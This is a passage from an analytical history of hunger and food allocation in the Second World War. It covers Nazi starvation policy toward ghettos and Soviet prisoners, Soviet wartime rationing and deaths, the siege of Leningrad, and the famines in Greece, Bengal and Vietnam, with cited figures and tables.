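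According to Feferman, officials of the Jewish councils in the ghettos had 1,665 calories a day, lawfully employed workers 1,220, refugees from other towns 807, and the unemployed even less. Feferman describes these figures as entitlements, but they make more sense as estimates of what people ate. If 1,665 calories had been half of the Polish ration, Poles would have been entitled to over 3,300, more than civilians in Germany got. Feferman's survival level of 2,400 calories is closer to what an active adult needs to stay healthy than to the level at which people start dying. The ghetto figures are far below both. In Warsaw, about a tenth of the ghetto's population died in 1941, the year before the Germans began deporting the rest to death camps.

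German officials argued over whether to starve the ghettos or use their labour. Neither side fully won, and how well people in the ghettos ate depended only partly on their usefulness to the German economy. Having a job improved a person's chances, and workers did better than refugees. But council officials, who could extort bribes, and a small group of rich Jews ate better than the workers.

### When labour ran short

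The invasion was supposed to last a few months, but by November 1941 the German army was still fighting outside Moscow and German industry had lost workers to the front. *Notes on outlines laid down by the Reichsmarschall* (1941) records Göring telling officials on 7 November that Hitler had completely changed his mind about prisoners of war and now wanted them in the arms industry. Soviet prisoners were to go to the coal mines first, then to the railways and to factories making tanks and guns. Göring wanted whole plants staffed by them, with Germans only as foremen. This was urgent because lack of food and shelter was reducing the number of available prisoners every day.

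Göring offered the prisoners very little in return for their work. They were to find their own food, such as cats and horses, and wear wooden shoes. Six days later, Wagner ordered that those who did not work should starve. Both instructions made a prisoner's claim to food depend on working, but most prisoners were by then too weak to work.

In December the economist Peter-Heinz Seraphim sent Thomas's office a report on Ukraine in which he made an unusually blunt economic case for feeding people. He asked who was supposed to produce anything when Germany was shooting the Jews, letting the prisoners die and starving the cities, and could spare no workers of its own to replace them. He wrote that Ukrainians who were to work had to be kept physically fit, for "very sober economic considerations". In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior official responsible for labour supply, complained that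 only 1.1 million were left of the 3.9 million Soviet prisoners Germany had once had.

In October 1942 Göring told the German public that the country had over six million foreign workers and over five million prisoners of war "who have to be supplied". In the same speech, published as *Field Marshal Hermann Goering's Broadcast (Excerpts)*, he promised that German workers would eat better than anyone else and that any unavoidable hunger would fall on the occupied countries. PHDN reports that two months earlier he had told the men who governed those countries that their job was to get as much as possible out of the inhabitants. Some of the food for the foreign workers in Germany came from their home countries, which left the people there with less to eat.

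Some employers went further and tied food to output. In the coal mines of Upper Silesia, managers sorted Soviet workers by how much they produced, then took food from those below the norm to reward those above it. Germans called this *Leistungsernährung*, or performance feeding, and late in the war the government extended it to other industries.

A simplified example shows why a manager with a fixed amount of food might take some from weaker prisoners to feed stronger ones. Suppose ten prisoners get 1,800 calories a day each and a body at rest uses 1,600. That leaves 200 calories each for work, or 2,000 in total. If the manager halves the rations of the two weakest and divides the 1,800 calories saved among the other eight, each of the eight has 425 calories for work, or 3,400 in total. The group can do 70% more work, but the two weakest starve. The method suited managers who expected to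 get replacements. A productive worker who fell ill could lose the food needed to recover.

The death rate among Soviet prisoners fell sharply after the winter of 1941–42. Two million had died by February 1942, an average of over 250,000 a month. Another 0.8 to 1.3 million died in the remaining 39 months of the war, depending on which total is right, or roughly 20,000 to 35,000 a month.

The demand for labour was probably an important reason for the fall in the death rate, but it cannot explain all of it. The weakest prisoners were already dead, spring had come, and the army took far fewer prisoners in the next three years than in its first six months in the Soviet Union. The timing also does not fit a simple explanation based on changed orders. Hundreds of thousands of prisoners died in the three months after Hitler changed his mind, when small increases in food came too late for men who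 had been starving since the summer. Even the lower death rate was far higher than that of any other group of prisoners that Germany put to work in large numbers, except those in concentration camps.

### Did usefulness decide who ate?

The treatment of Soviet prisoners is the best evidence that usefulness to Germany affected who was fed. Nazi racial doctrine ranked them as low in the summer of 1942 as it had a year earlier, but Germany's need for miners and factory hands had grown, and deaths among the prisoners fell. The town rations, the exemption for the oil district and performance feeding all followed the same logic.

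The treatment of Jewish workers is the best evidence against it. Seraphim reported that Jews had made up more than half the population of many Ukrainian towns and had done almost all the skilled trade work there. They had caused no particular trouble, and the army was satisfied with their work. Police units, with Ukrainian militia and some army volunteers, had nevertheless shot 150,000 to 200,000 of them by December 1941 with no regard for the economy, including craftsmen whom the army could not replace.

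The official ration scales of November 1941 show the same priority. All Jews were in the lowest group whatever their work, with half the ration of a non-Jew who did nothing useful, while everyone else was ranked by their work. A Jewish bootmaker supplying the German army was entitled to 420 calories, and a Ukrainian in the same workshop to 1,200.

Seraphim did list one economic advantage of the shootings, the removal of "superfluous eaters" from the towns. Feferman argues that the regime's pragmatists and ideologists agreed on this point, the pragmatists because they wanted the food and the ideologists because they blamed Jews for Germany's hunger and defeat in the First World War. The shortage of food may have hastened the killing, but it cannot explain why the police chose to kill the skilled workers and leave unemployed Ukrainians alive.

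Racial rank also shaped how the Germans used the people they did decide to feed. Under Göring's notes of 7 November, officials were to leave "Asiatic" prisoners near the front if possible and keep Soviet workers away from Germans. Hitler refused to conscript all German women for work, despite the labour shortage. In Germany itself, Jews got less food than their neighbours, but Feferman finds no record of them starving, partly because the government did not want to alienate other Germans who would have seen it. Their protection from hunger, which lasted until the deportations, did not depend on their usefulness or racial rank.

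Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Klemann, in a chapter in Broadberry and Harrison, points out that Germany took a large share of output from productive western Europe, where relatively few people died, while racism and continuous fighting raised mortality in less productive Poland and the Soviet Union. According to Ó Gráda, people in Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway had 2,300 to 2,800 calories a day. These populations were useful to Germany, but the Nazis also ranked most of them highly, so comparing countries cannot separate the two causes. France is a partial exception, because its workers were among the most valuable in occupied Europe but its rations supplied only 1,180 calories a day.

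Violence could also override economic need for reasons that had little to do with racial theory. In the spring of 1943 an army officer in Belarus decided to burn all the villages in one area and shoot the inhabitants because partisans were hiding there as farm workers. The German commissioner in Minsk complained to Berlin that such operations were reducing the region's food deliveries and increasing the number of partisans, but the civil administration had no power to stop the operations.

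Usefulness mattered mostly among people whom the regime had not already decided to kill, and the Germans largely determined who counted as useful. The engineers and textile workers of the northern cities were highly productive in May 1941. The planners called them "redundant" in the guidelines because they intended to close the factories in order to take the workers' grain.

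## The Soviet Union, 1941 to 1945: hunger behind the front

The Soviet government also gave more food to people whose work it needed. Unlike the German administration across the front, it had no plan to starve the rest, but it did not have enough to feed them. By November 1942 Germany held land where 42% of the Soviet population had lived before the war, according to figures that Michael Haynes quotes. The country consumed less than half as much grain in 1942 as in 1940 (Goldman 2015, in *Hunger and War*). Historians already knew that Leningrad had starved under siege. *Hunger and War*, a collection of archival studies that Goldman edited with Donald Filtzer, showed that people also starved in factory towns far from the fighting, including arms workers, whom the government fed better than almost any other civilians.

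### How a shrinking economy put 61% of its output into the war

Harrison rebuilt the Soviet national accounts from more than 250 series on physical output. He valued everything at 1937 production costs, which removes wartime price swings.

| Billion rubles at 1937 factor cost | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 253.9 | 218.7 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |
| Net imports | 0 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
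| Military spending | 43.9 | 61.8 | 101.4 | 113.2 | 117.2 |
| Left for other uses | 210.0 | 157.2 | 73.2 | 91.2 | 126.0 |
| Working population, millions | 86.8 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.1 |
| Left per worker, 1940 = 100 | 100 | 89 | 55 | 66 | 78 |

Soviet military spending rose from 17% of output in 1940 to 61% in 1942 because spending more than doubled and output fell by a third. The two changes contributed about equally. If output had stayed at its 1940 level, the 1942 spending would have taken 40% of it. Foreign supplies were worth 7.8 billion rubles, and if all of them went to the armed forces, the military took 56% of the country's own output.

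The amount left for everything else fell by two-thirds, from 210 to 73.2 billion rubles. The workforce also shrank, mostly because the Germans had overrun many towns and villages, so the amount per worker fell less, to 55% of the 1940 level. That figure counts soldiers as workers, although the military budget fed and clothed them. Without soldiers, it is 66%. But civilian workers probably had more people to support than before the war, since many soldiers had left families behind.

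The defence industry nearly quadrupled its output between 1940 and 1942 while its workforce grew by only half, largely because long production runs made weapons cheaper to produce. Output fell by about 60% in both civilian industry and farming. In November 1942 the Soviet side of the front still held at least 58% of the pre-war population, as well as refugees from the west, so farm output per head had fallen by a third or more.

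Household consumption recovered later than the resources left per worker, shown in the last row of the table. Those resources began to recover in 1943, but Harrison estimates that consumption per worker was lowest that year, at perhaps three-fifths of its 1940 level, and rose to four-fifths in 1944. The delay occurred because net disinvestment in 1942 had let households consume nearly everything not used for the war, as well as old stocks. An economy can't do this for long, because arms factories need coal, steel and railways. By 1943 the government was putting resources back into them, so households' share of the non-war resources fell even as the total grew.

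Sales figures support this timing. At 1940 prices, shops and farm markets sold 58% as much per worker in 1942 as in 1940, and 55% as much in 1943. The difference between the two years is small, and the figures exclude food people grew for themselves, so the low point could have come in either year.

### Rations by occupation

Rationing began in Moscow and Leningrad on 18 July 1941 and gradually spread to all townspeople and to rural wage earners. Harrison estimates that it covered about half the population, including soldiers. According to H-Soz-Kult, a website for historians, it covered 62 to 80.5 million civilians and about 11 million soldiers. Bread supplied 80 to 90% of the calories and protein in the ration.

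Workers in heavy or dangerous jobs, such as underground miners, got the largest rations, followed by other manual workers, office staff and then dependants (adults without a job). Children, nursing mothers and people already ill from starvation could get supplements. Raisa Smelaya was fourteen when she left for Kazakhstan, where she worked twelve-hour shifts in the foundry of a munitions factory. Goldman and Filtzer (2023) print her account in *Крепость темная и суровая*, the Russian edition of *Fortress Dark and Stern*. She got a kilogram of wet black bread a day and her mother got 300 grams. They shared watered-down factory soup and boiled potato peelings that she had found in the rubbish.

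Historians disagree about the purpose of the ration scales. Some think the government was rewarding the people it valued most, while Goldman and Filtzer argue that the scales mainly followed physical need, because a foundry worker burns far more energy than a clerk. Hessler (2016), reviewing *Hunger and War*, calls this a benign view of the Soviet state. Alexopoulos (2018), another reviewer of the book, points out that senior managers, skilled workers and staff in priority industries got extra. Need explains the order of the main groups but not these extras. The gaps between groups were also much too wide for need to explain, since an adult at rest burns roughly 1,600 calories a day and 300 grams of bread supplies perhaps 600.

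The government did not adjust rations for body size either. A large man and a small woman doing the same job got the same ration, which may be one reason fewer women died.

People often received less food than they were entitled to on their ration cards, because food rotted, disappeared or never arrived. In March 1943 Ivan Bednov, who worked at an ammunition factory in Chelyabinsk in the Urals, complained in a letter that the canteen tore off workers' grain coupons but served them cabbage or stewed turnips instead. He described "dugouts of death" in which five to seven sick people died every day.

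### Canteens, gardens and markets

Canteens replaced the family kitchen because so many women worked in factories and so many workers were far from home. They served about 16 billion meals in 1943, or some 44 million a day. One factory in Chapaevsk had to feed 1,400 workers with 40 spoons, 40 bowls and 15 glasses. Scurvy was common, and in 1944 canteens handed out 4.3 billion doses of vitamin supplements, which people made from whatever they could find.

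The historian William Moskoff thinks the government put its resources into the army and largely left civilians to feed themselves. The Soviet historian U. G. Cherniavskii emphasized that the government remained the largest single supplier of food in the towns, and Goldman agrees. According to H-Soz-Kult, state organizations provided 73 to 83% of civilians' food. In 1942, however, townspeople got less than three-quarters of the calories that doctors recommended. If both figures are right, state food covered at most 55 to 62% of what townspeople needed. Moskoff is therefore right that nobody could rely on the government alone, though most people would have been much worse off without it.

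The rest of civilians' food came from factory farms, allotments and the farm markets, where peasants could legally sell their own produce at any price. Market prices in 1943 were ten times their pre-war level. State shops charged only 14% more than before the war, excluding alcohol and tobacco, but had little to sell. People spent more than twice as much at the markets as in the state shops that year, though the markets supplied just under a quarter of the goods. Public-sector wages had risen by only about a third by 1945. Workers who had only their wages could buy very little at these prices, so people with something to barter, such as a coat or a watch, ate better than those who had fled with nothing.

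### Privilege, levelling and theft

Officials and managers had better canteens than their workers and diverted food to their own homes. Goldman and Filtzer call this self-provisioning, and it widened the official gaps between groups. A practice they call levelling narrowed those gaps. Managers and local organizations took food meant for well-supplied workers and gave it to children, evacuees and others who were starving. *Life and Death on Stalin's Home Front* (Goldman 2021) credits levelling with keeping many of the weaker groups alive. But the food came from workers who were themselves short of calories, so levelling probably also weakened some of the people the government had tried to protect.

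Theft was widespread. Some people stole to supply the black market and others just to feed their families. A young woman at a cotton mill used to soak her clothes in cottonseed oil so that her little brother could suck it out when she got home. According to Goldman and Filtzer, ordinary people protested about officials' privileges but accepted the ranking of rations.

Managers could also cut the rations of workers who missed their output targets. Haynes calls this a vicious circle, because a worker with less food falls further behind. German mine managers in Upper Silesia did much the same to Soviet prisoners.

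### Collective farmers

Collective farmers generally had no ration cards. They lived mainly on food from their own small plots, and on what was left of the harvest after the state took its deliveries. The number of people working on collective farms fell from 47 million in 1940 to under 23 million in 1942 because of occupation and conscription. The army also took the horses, and tractor production collapsed. By 1945 four out of five collective farmers were women, and they did most of the work by hand.

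Some peasants made a lot of money at the markets. Farming households saved nearly two-fifths of their cash income in 1942, mainly because there was nothing to spend it on, and a currency reform after the war wiped out most of these savings. Harrison thinks food producers lost the advantage they had in the First World War, when they could keep their grain, but the evidence for this is largely anecdotal. In Siberia, the death rate in 1942 was 21 per thousand in the countryside and 29 in the towns, even though the villages had more small children and old people. So it may still have been safer to live where food was grown. Peasants whom the government had sent to the factories ran away to their villages in large numbers.

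### Housing, fuel and sanitation

By the autumn of 1942 the government had moved more than 2,400 factories and up to 25 million people east. Kamensk-Uralskii, a small town in the Urals, grew from 50,000 people to 100,000 within a few weeks. It had no housing for the newcomers, little clean water and no sewers, and each inhabitant could visit the bathhouse only once every 37 days. Such infrequent bathing was dangerous because it helped lice spread typhus.

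Workers put up factory walls around machines that were already running, and many slept beside the machines. Others lived in dugouts, pits roofed with earth, or in barracks without kitchens, toilets, heating or running water. Better housing was unlikely, since construction output was 30% of its 1940 level in 1942 and still 42% in 1945.

Most fuel went to the army and the arms industry, so people lived and worked in cold and often dark rooms. The cold made their hunger worse, because a cold body needs more food. When town waterworks ran out of fuel, bathhouses and blocks of flats lost their water. Bakeries also sometimes had to close for lack of fuel, and many people had almost nothing to eat besides their daily bread.

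Soviet towns were already unhealthy before the war. In *The hazards of urban life in late Stalinist Russia*, Filtzer (2010) compares sanitation, water and diet in five industrial regions between 1943 and 1953 and finds that living conditions were about fifty years behind those of western Europe. Measles, typhus and typhoid spread along the evacuation routes in 1941 and 1942, but health workers contained the epidemics despite severe shortages of doctors, soap and hot water.

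### Deaths in the industrial towns

Filtzer used regional death registers for 1940 to 1944 to study who died in the towns behind the front, and when. Hessler summarizes the results as two waves of deaths. From late 1941 to the end of 1942, evacuation, hunger and epidemics killed mainly babies, old people and the sick. Infant mortality in the Russian republic reached 345 deaths per 1,000 births. The second wave peaked in 1943 and 1944 and mostly killed men aged 30 to 59. They died of starvation, often together with tuberculosis, which kills underfed people more easily. In every region Filtzer studied except Moscow, starvation and tuberculosis caused most of the additional deaths in those two years.

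The second wave came even though average calories were rising in 1943. These men had been living on too little for two years. Someone who eats 300 calories a day less than he uses loses about a kilogram a month at first, assuming the usual 7,700 calories per kilogram of body fat. The loss slows as the body adapts, but it cannot continue indefinitely, and a small increase in food stops it only if it closes the gap. Men also needed more food than women and did much of the heaviest work. *Hunger and War* concludes that male defence workers were beginning to starve by 1944, although they were the best-fed civilians in the country.

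Chelyabinsk, one of the main centres of arms production, seems to have been among the worst affected cities. An anonymous forum user, TheMarcksPlan (2020), posted several of Filtzer's tables online and concluded from them that the city's adult death rate in 1944 was more than four times the 1940 rate. This figure is second-hand, and conscription could explain part of the increase because it removed many of the healthiest men. The figure is consistent with Bednov's letter from the city a year earlier.

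National totals hid much of this because births had collapsed. Small children had accounted for a large share of deaths before the war, so a fall in births also meant many fewer deaths. A hypothetical town of 100,000 people has 4,000 births in a peacetime year. A fifth of the babies, 800, die, as do 1,000 other people. The death rate is 18 per thousand, the same as the Soviet Union's in 1940. In wartime, births fall to 1,000 and infant deaths to 200, while deaths among everyone else double to 2,000. The overall rate is then 22 per thousand, an increase of less than a quarter. If deaths among everyone else had risen by 60%, the overall rate would not have changed.

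This affects how to read the official death rates Harrison reports, which are incomplete and probably leave out people killed by enemy action. The rates rise from 18 per thousand in 1940 to 24 in 1942, then fall to 9 in 1945. In 1998, Harrison attributed the fall after 1942 to the earlier deaths of the weakest people. He was probably right about the old and the sick. But Filtzer's registers show that middle-aged men were dying in greater numbers in 1943 and 1944, which the overall rate does not reveal because it includes far fewer babies.

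The government knew that its arms workers were in poor health. Their sickness rate doubled from its prewar level, according to Filtzer (2017). Officials could not remove the causes, so they pressured doctors to write fewer sick notes. Absences did not fall until the end of 1944, when people had more to eat.

Goldman and Filtzer estimate that 8.5 million civilians died of hunger and infection in the whole country. Subtracting the roughly 4 million who died under German occupation would leave over 4 million for Leningrad and the rest of Soviet-held territory. This is only a rough indication, because the two figures may not cover quite the same causes of death.

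### Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut Leningrad off by land in September 1941, with about 2.7 million people inside. Authorities cut the bread ration five times that autumn. At its lowest, from 20 November to 25 December, manual workers got 250 grams a day and office workers, dependants and children got 125. *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes and the children's teeth are set on edge*, a medical article on the later effects of famine, gives a dependant's full official ration that winter as 460 calories a day but puts the real amount closer to 300. Since 125 grams of bread contains somewhat under 300 calories, dependants were evidently getting almost nothing but bread.

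The ration ranking made little sense in a city where the factories had stopped. Workers lay motionless to save energy like everybody else, but they still got twice as much bread. Alexis Peri, who studied diaries from the siege for *Hunger and War*, found that people blamed the unequal rations more than they blamed the Germans. They described canteen staff as a new elite and were suspicious of anyone who looked healthy. Doctors treated starvation as a disease, which they called nutritional dystrophy, and noticed that men died much sooner than women. The city had few epidemics, so most victims died of hunger itself, unlike in earlier Russian famines.

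Supplies brought across Lake Ladoga eased the famine after the first winter, but severe malnutrition continued. The siege ended in January 1944. There is no firm total for the deaths. Soviet officials counted about 670,000, Goldman and Filtzer give a range of 700,000 to 1 million, and Harrison gives 1 million, two-fifths of the city's pre-war population. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a study of people born during famines, uses 700,000 but describes that figure as almost certainly too low.

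Births in Leningrad fell from 66,604 in 1940 to 12,987 in 1942, which confirms how bad the first winter was. In October 1942, about nine months after the worst of the famine, 62 babies were born in the whole city.

### Why the home front held

Soviet hunger in the Second World War was more severe and widespread than in 1917, as Goldman notes, but there were no food riots or mass protests.

The most important difference from 1916 was that the government could now take grain from the collective farms, even though peasants had as little reason to sell it. The army and the arms factories got enough to keep going, and the shortage fell on the whole civilian population, rural and urban. Stalin had created this system in the early 1930s, causing terrible suffering, and it worked in wartime mainly because farmers could not refuse.

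It is harder to say how much coercion kept workers at their machines. Between 1940 and 1945 the courts convicted workers 9.8 million times for absenteeism or leaving a job without permission. Haynes compares this to a third of the urban labour force, though some 3 million convictions came before the invasion. Most of those convicted lost part of their pay, and about 385,000 went to labour camps, where rations were among the lowest in the country. More than 600,000 prisoners died in the camp system during the war. Yet workers kept running away. By one estimate, the economy in 1943 got only a little over half of the people the government had called up for work. Managers and judges were often unwilling or unable to enforce the law, and Goldman and Filtzer write of a "failure of repression". They think most people stayed because they wanted to defeat Germany.

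Haynes finds this a strange way to describe a government that convicted so many of its own workers, deported entire nationalities and whose secret police courts sentenced more than 40,000 people to death. He adds that workers in every country, including Nazi Germany, supported their governments' wars, so their support is little evidence of what kind of government it was. He has a point, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. The law clearly failed to stop people leaving, but it could still have frightened many of those who stayed. Food may have done more than the courts to keep them in their jobs, because the ration card and the canteen came with the job.

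Harrison thinks patriotism took a year or two to become strong everywhere, because some people at first hoped that German rule might be better than Stalin's. News of mass shootings and starvation under the occupation ended that hope. In the meantime, quick decisions about evacuation and arms production kept the country in the war.

Haynes makes three other objections to *Fortress Dark and Stern*. One is that the book hardly covers the countryside, although families who depended on farming made up 60% of the population in 1940. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in living standards, and Goldman and Filtzer themselves say the peasants would need a separate book. He also complains that they write about "the state" without asking who controlled it and whose interests it served. Officials and managers were 5 to 6% of the public-sector workforce throughout the war, and the self-provisioning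 that the book documents suggests their interests often differed from those of their workers. Finally, he argues that the book treats the war purely as a defence against fascism, when the same factories also supplied the conquest of the Baltic states and part of Poland, and an army of over a million men facing Japan. Feeding those soldiers also affected civilians. Australian Book Review's *Miracles on the home front* notes that Goldman and Filtzer tell much the same story as Russians who had lived through the war told in the 1960s, that people suffered stoically and victory justified their suffering.

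Allied aid shortened the hunger but came too late to prevent the worst of it. In 1943, the resources left per worker after military spending were 66% of the 1940 level. Without net imports, the same military spending would have left 52%. These imports included vehicles, metals and machinery as well as food. The food went mainly to the army, and soldiers who ate American supplies left more Soviet grain for the towns. The Soviet government also took some grain from Iran, whose northern half it occupied, during the famine there in 1942.

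Food deliveries increased sharply in the summer of 1943, and by mid-1944 they exceeded what the army needed. By then the Red Army had also recovered most of the occupied farmland, although at first this increased the number of people the government had to feed more than it increased the grain supply. The government now had enough food to nurse starving people back to health. But famine returned in 1946–47, and rationing lasted until December 1947.

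## Famine in colonies and occupied countries, 1941 to 1945

The consumption figures for the great powers leave out many of the people who suffered most from the war. The 16% fall in British purchases per head covers only the United Kingdom and not Bengal, a province of British India where about two million people died of famine. Figures for Japan also leave out Java and Vietnam. According to Huff's *World War II and Southeast Asia* (2020), 4.5 million Southeast Asian civilians died under Japanese occupation, and by 1945 the region's output had dropped to half its pre-war level or less. Even before it attacked, Japan had decided to send no goods or medicines there.

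The table covers six famines in places that the great powers ruled, occupied or fought over. Most of the totals come from Ó Gráda's survey for VoxEU. The others come from Huff's *Food and Famine in Southeast Asia* (2020), Gunn's *The Great Vietnamese Famine of 1944-45 Revisited*, and de Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey's *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (2023).

| Famine | Deaths | Share of population | Sources |
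|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, from 1941 | about 300,000 | 5% | VoxEU |
| Western Netherlands, 1944–45 | 15,000–35,500 | 0.3–0.8% | VoxEU; de Zwarte and colleagues |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | about 2.1 million | 3% | VoxEU |
| Henan (China), 1942–43 | about 2 million | 5% | VoxEU |
| Java, 1943–45 | 1.3–2.4 million | 3–6% | VoxEU; Huff |
| Vietnam, 1944–45 | 0.6–2 million | 3–10% | Gunn; Huff |

The Dutch total is the most reliable because officials kept registering deaths during the famine. Its upper end includes 12,500 excess deaths in the rural west, some of which may have had other causes. For Vietnam, the lowest estimates are French and the highest come from the Vietnamese government, and each side blamed the other after the war. Huff estimates one million deaths and places them in the north, so the death rate there must have been well above the national rate. In Henan, drought and war together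 caused the famine, and another two to three million people fled.

### Greece

Germany and its Axis partners occupied Greece in the spring of 1941, and the Allies blockaded it along with the rest of occupied Europe. Famine began the same year. Official rations were minimal, the authorities had little control over supplies, and ordinary markets had stopped working. Black markets were everywhere. People traded clothes, household goods, medicines and sex for food, and families with nothing left to trade had hardly any other way to get it.

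Food aid from abroad began to arrive on neutral Swedish ships in November 1942, more than a year into the famine. It helped, but how many lives it saved is hard to say. Some evidence comes from the island of Chios. In most famines, deaths rise by the largest proportion among older children, who rarely die in normal times. Deaths at ages 10 to 14 did not follow this pattern in the towns of Chios, and the historian who found this credited soup kitchens for schoolchildren. De Zwarte and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many children of each age were living there. Many people fled the island, so fewer children may have died partly because fewer remained.

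### How the war raised the price of rice in Bengal

Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off Bengal's imports of Burmese rice, which were a small part of the province's food supply. The British feared an invasion by sea, so they removed about 40,000 tons of rice from three coastal districts and took or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. Fishermen and boatmen lost their living, and moving rice became more expensive. In October a cyclone struck the coastal district of Midnapur, and a fungus damaged the main rice crop, which farmers harvest around December. Other Indian provinces then held on to their grain. The central government had planned for them to send Bengal 370,000 tons over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

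By then rice prices had been climbing for most of a year. Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) traces the early rise to war finance. The army was building in Bengal on an unprecedented scale, and the government paid for much of it by printing money. Britain had promised to repay more than half of India's war spending later, but India's central bank could treat these promises as assets and issue notes worth about two and a half times as much. Sen calls the result a "boom famine", in which people whose incomes rose with war spending could outbid everyone else for rice.

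The government also protected Calcutta, which produced more than half of India's war-related output. By the end of 1942, employer and government schemes guaranteed food to more than a million of the city's workers and their families. That December, officials seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city. When their attempts to buy at controlled prices failed, they resumed buying in the countryside at market prices in March 1943, and rural prices rose sharply.

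Sen uses the term *exchange entitlement* for the food a person can get in return for what they have to sell. Farm records from Birbhum district show what happened to a labourer who had only his work to sell.

| Birbhum district, December 1941 = 100 | Dec 1941 | Nov 1942 | May 1943 | Jan 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of rice | 100 | 221 | 557 | 257 |
| Daily wage, unskilled man | 100 | 84 | 135 | 168 |
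| Rice that a day's wage would buy | 100 | 38 | 24 | 65 |

Barbers did even worse, because people short of food put off haircuts. Farmers who grew rice had some protection, since they could eat it or sell it at the new price. A survey of 386 villages found that 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasant and sharecropping families. Starvation was worst in the summer and autumn of 1943, but deaths peaked that December, as cholera, malaria and smallpox spread among people weakened by hunger.

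### Was there enough rice?

Sen argues that Bengal had enough food in 1943 but that the poor could not afford it. From official figures, he calculates that the rice supply that year was only 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. He then adds wheat, allows for population growth and leaves out the extra grain that arrived in the last months of 1943. These adjustments mostly weaken his case, but supply per head is still nearly 7% above 1941. Sen blames the sharper price rise of 1943 on a mediocre harvest combined with speculation and panic hoarding.

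In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, Ó Gráda (2010) replies that food was short and that officials searched for the hoards without finding them. In June 1943 village committees, with thirty thousand temporary workers, searched the countryside. They recorded just over 300,000 tons of rice, and the provincial government considered almost none of it surplus. In August 2,850 officers searched homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah for two days and found about a month's supply. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice. Traders with hidden stocks should have rushed to sell after the good harvest at the end of the year, yet in early 1944 rice cost about as much in real terms as two years earlier.

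These findings are strong evidence against large-scale hoarding but weaker evidence about the size of the harvest, because by the summer people with money had been eating the crop for months.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison year. Sen's own figures put supply in 1941 about 16% below the five-year average. The harvest of late 1942 could therefore be better than that of late 1940, which fed Bengal in 1941, and still be far worse than that of late 1941. Official forecasts put the main crop of late 1942 at less than half the previous year's in six districts, most of them in the west. Sen can answer that food was plentiful in 1942, so Bengal should have had some left in store at the start of 1943, but nobody kept records of stocks.

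The official harvest figures are doubtful. The historian Tauger cited research on the fungus to challenge Sen in the *New York Review of Books*, and Sen objected that the data came from two research stations in a province of 27 districts. Ó Gráda accepts that the size of the shortfall cannot be established. One minister said in February 1943 that Bengal had grown 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million, while a leading merchant thought the province was only a million tons short.

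The geography of the deaths favours Sen's explanation, which is based on who could obtain food. The harvest fell most in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east, which normally had to buy rice from elsewhere. Across 24 districts, Ó Gráda finds no clear link between the fall in farm output and the rise in the death rate, and he agrees that this fits Sen's explanation. According to *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food*, later research has largely supported Sen's position.

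A modest shortfall seems to fit the evidence best. Even a normal harvest gave Bengal less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or his equivalent, so a loss of 5% mattered. Sen's lowest estimate of the 1943 supply, 9.07 million tons of rice and wheat together, is slightly below what the minister said the province needed in rice alone. Bengal could have more food than in 1941 and still not have enough for everyone after the army and Calcutta had bought theirs.

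Ó Gráda and Sen differ more over what could have been done. Hoarding could have been remedied within Bengal, but a rice shortage would have required grain from outside, and only the war cabinet in London could provide the ships. At the end of July 1943 Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, asked the cabinet for grain. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Ceylon for instructions. In September it refused to divert any more ships before the next harvest, although the commander of British forces in India had argued that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. The minister for war transport said he was already short of ships for planned operations. The shortage of ships was real, but Britain was holding millions of tons of food in reserve at home, and Ó Gráda concludes that the famine was "the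 product of wartime priorities". In *Demographic crisis*, a shorter account in History Ireland, he writes that Bengal could have managed the shortfall in peacetime.

### Vietnam

Vietnam was a French colony whose administration answered to the Vichy government in France. From 1940 the administration shared the country with the Japanese army, which took full control on 9 March 1945. The crowded north had long relied on rice from the Mekong delta in the south, by one estimate about 100,000 tonnes a year.

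From late 1942 the French administration in Indochina made farmers sell it a quota of rice, largely to meet Japanese demands. The quota was based on how much land a farmer worked and was not reduced after a bad harvest. The official price was 19 piasters per 100 kg, while the market price was 54. Farmers who fell short had to buy the missing rice at the market price and sell it to the administration at the official one. Deliveries from Tonkin, the northernmost region, rose from 130,305 tonnes in 1943 to 186,130 tonnes in 1944. The Japanese also made farmers replace some of their food crops with cotton, oil plants and jute for sacks. American bombing stopped northern coal from reaching Saigon, so power stations there burned rice and maize.

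American submarines, mines and aircraft also cut the sea route. Rice shipments from south to north fell from 126,670 tonnes in 1942 to 29,700 in 1943 and 6,830 in 1944. Drought and insects reduced the 1944 harvest by 19%, and typhoons damaged the autumn crop. The historian David Marr, whom Gunn quotes, thinks 60,000 tonnes of southern rice by October 1944 could have prevented mass famine. That is less than a third of what Tonkin's farmers had to hand over that year, although some of their rice presumably fed northern towns.

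The French administration in Indochina knew how to prevent a famine. When drought hit in 1937, it surveyed rice stocks province by province, banned exports from Laos, lent money to steady prices and paid for 192,000 days of work on roads. In 1944 trains were still running along much of the line between Saigon and Hanoi, but the Japanese army had priority in using them. After taking over from the French in March 1945, with the famine at its height, the Japanese ignored warnings for at least two weeks. Boats carrying southern rice reached Tonkin only in late June, when the worst was over.

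Huff (2019), in *Causes and consequences of the Great Vietnam Famine, 1944–5*, treats the typhoons as the immediate cause and argues that the Japanese, the French or the Americans could each have limited the famine. Gunn puts most of the responsibility on Japan, which exported Indochinese rice to other parts of its empire while people were starving. The two views are fairly close, since bad weather was common in northern Vietnam and became so deadly only after the quotas had used up the reserves. But the Americans had at least some idea of what sinking ships would do, since Allied intelligence described one vessel that a submarine sank in April 1944 as carrying badly needed rice to the north.

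### The western Netherlands

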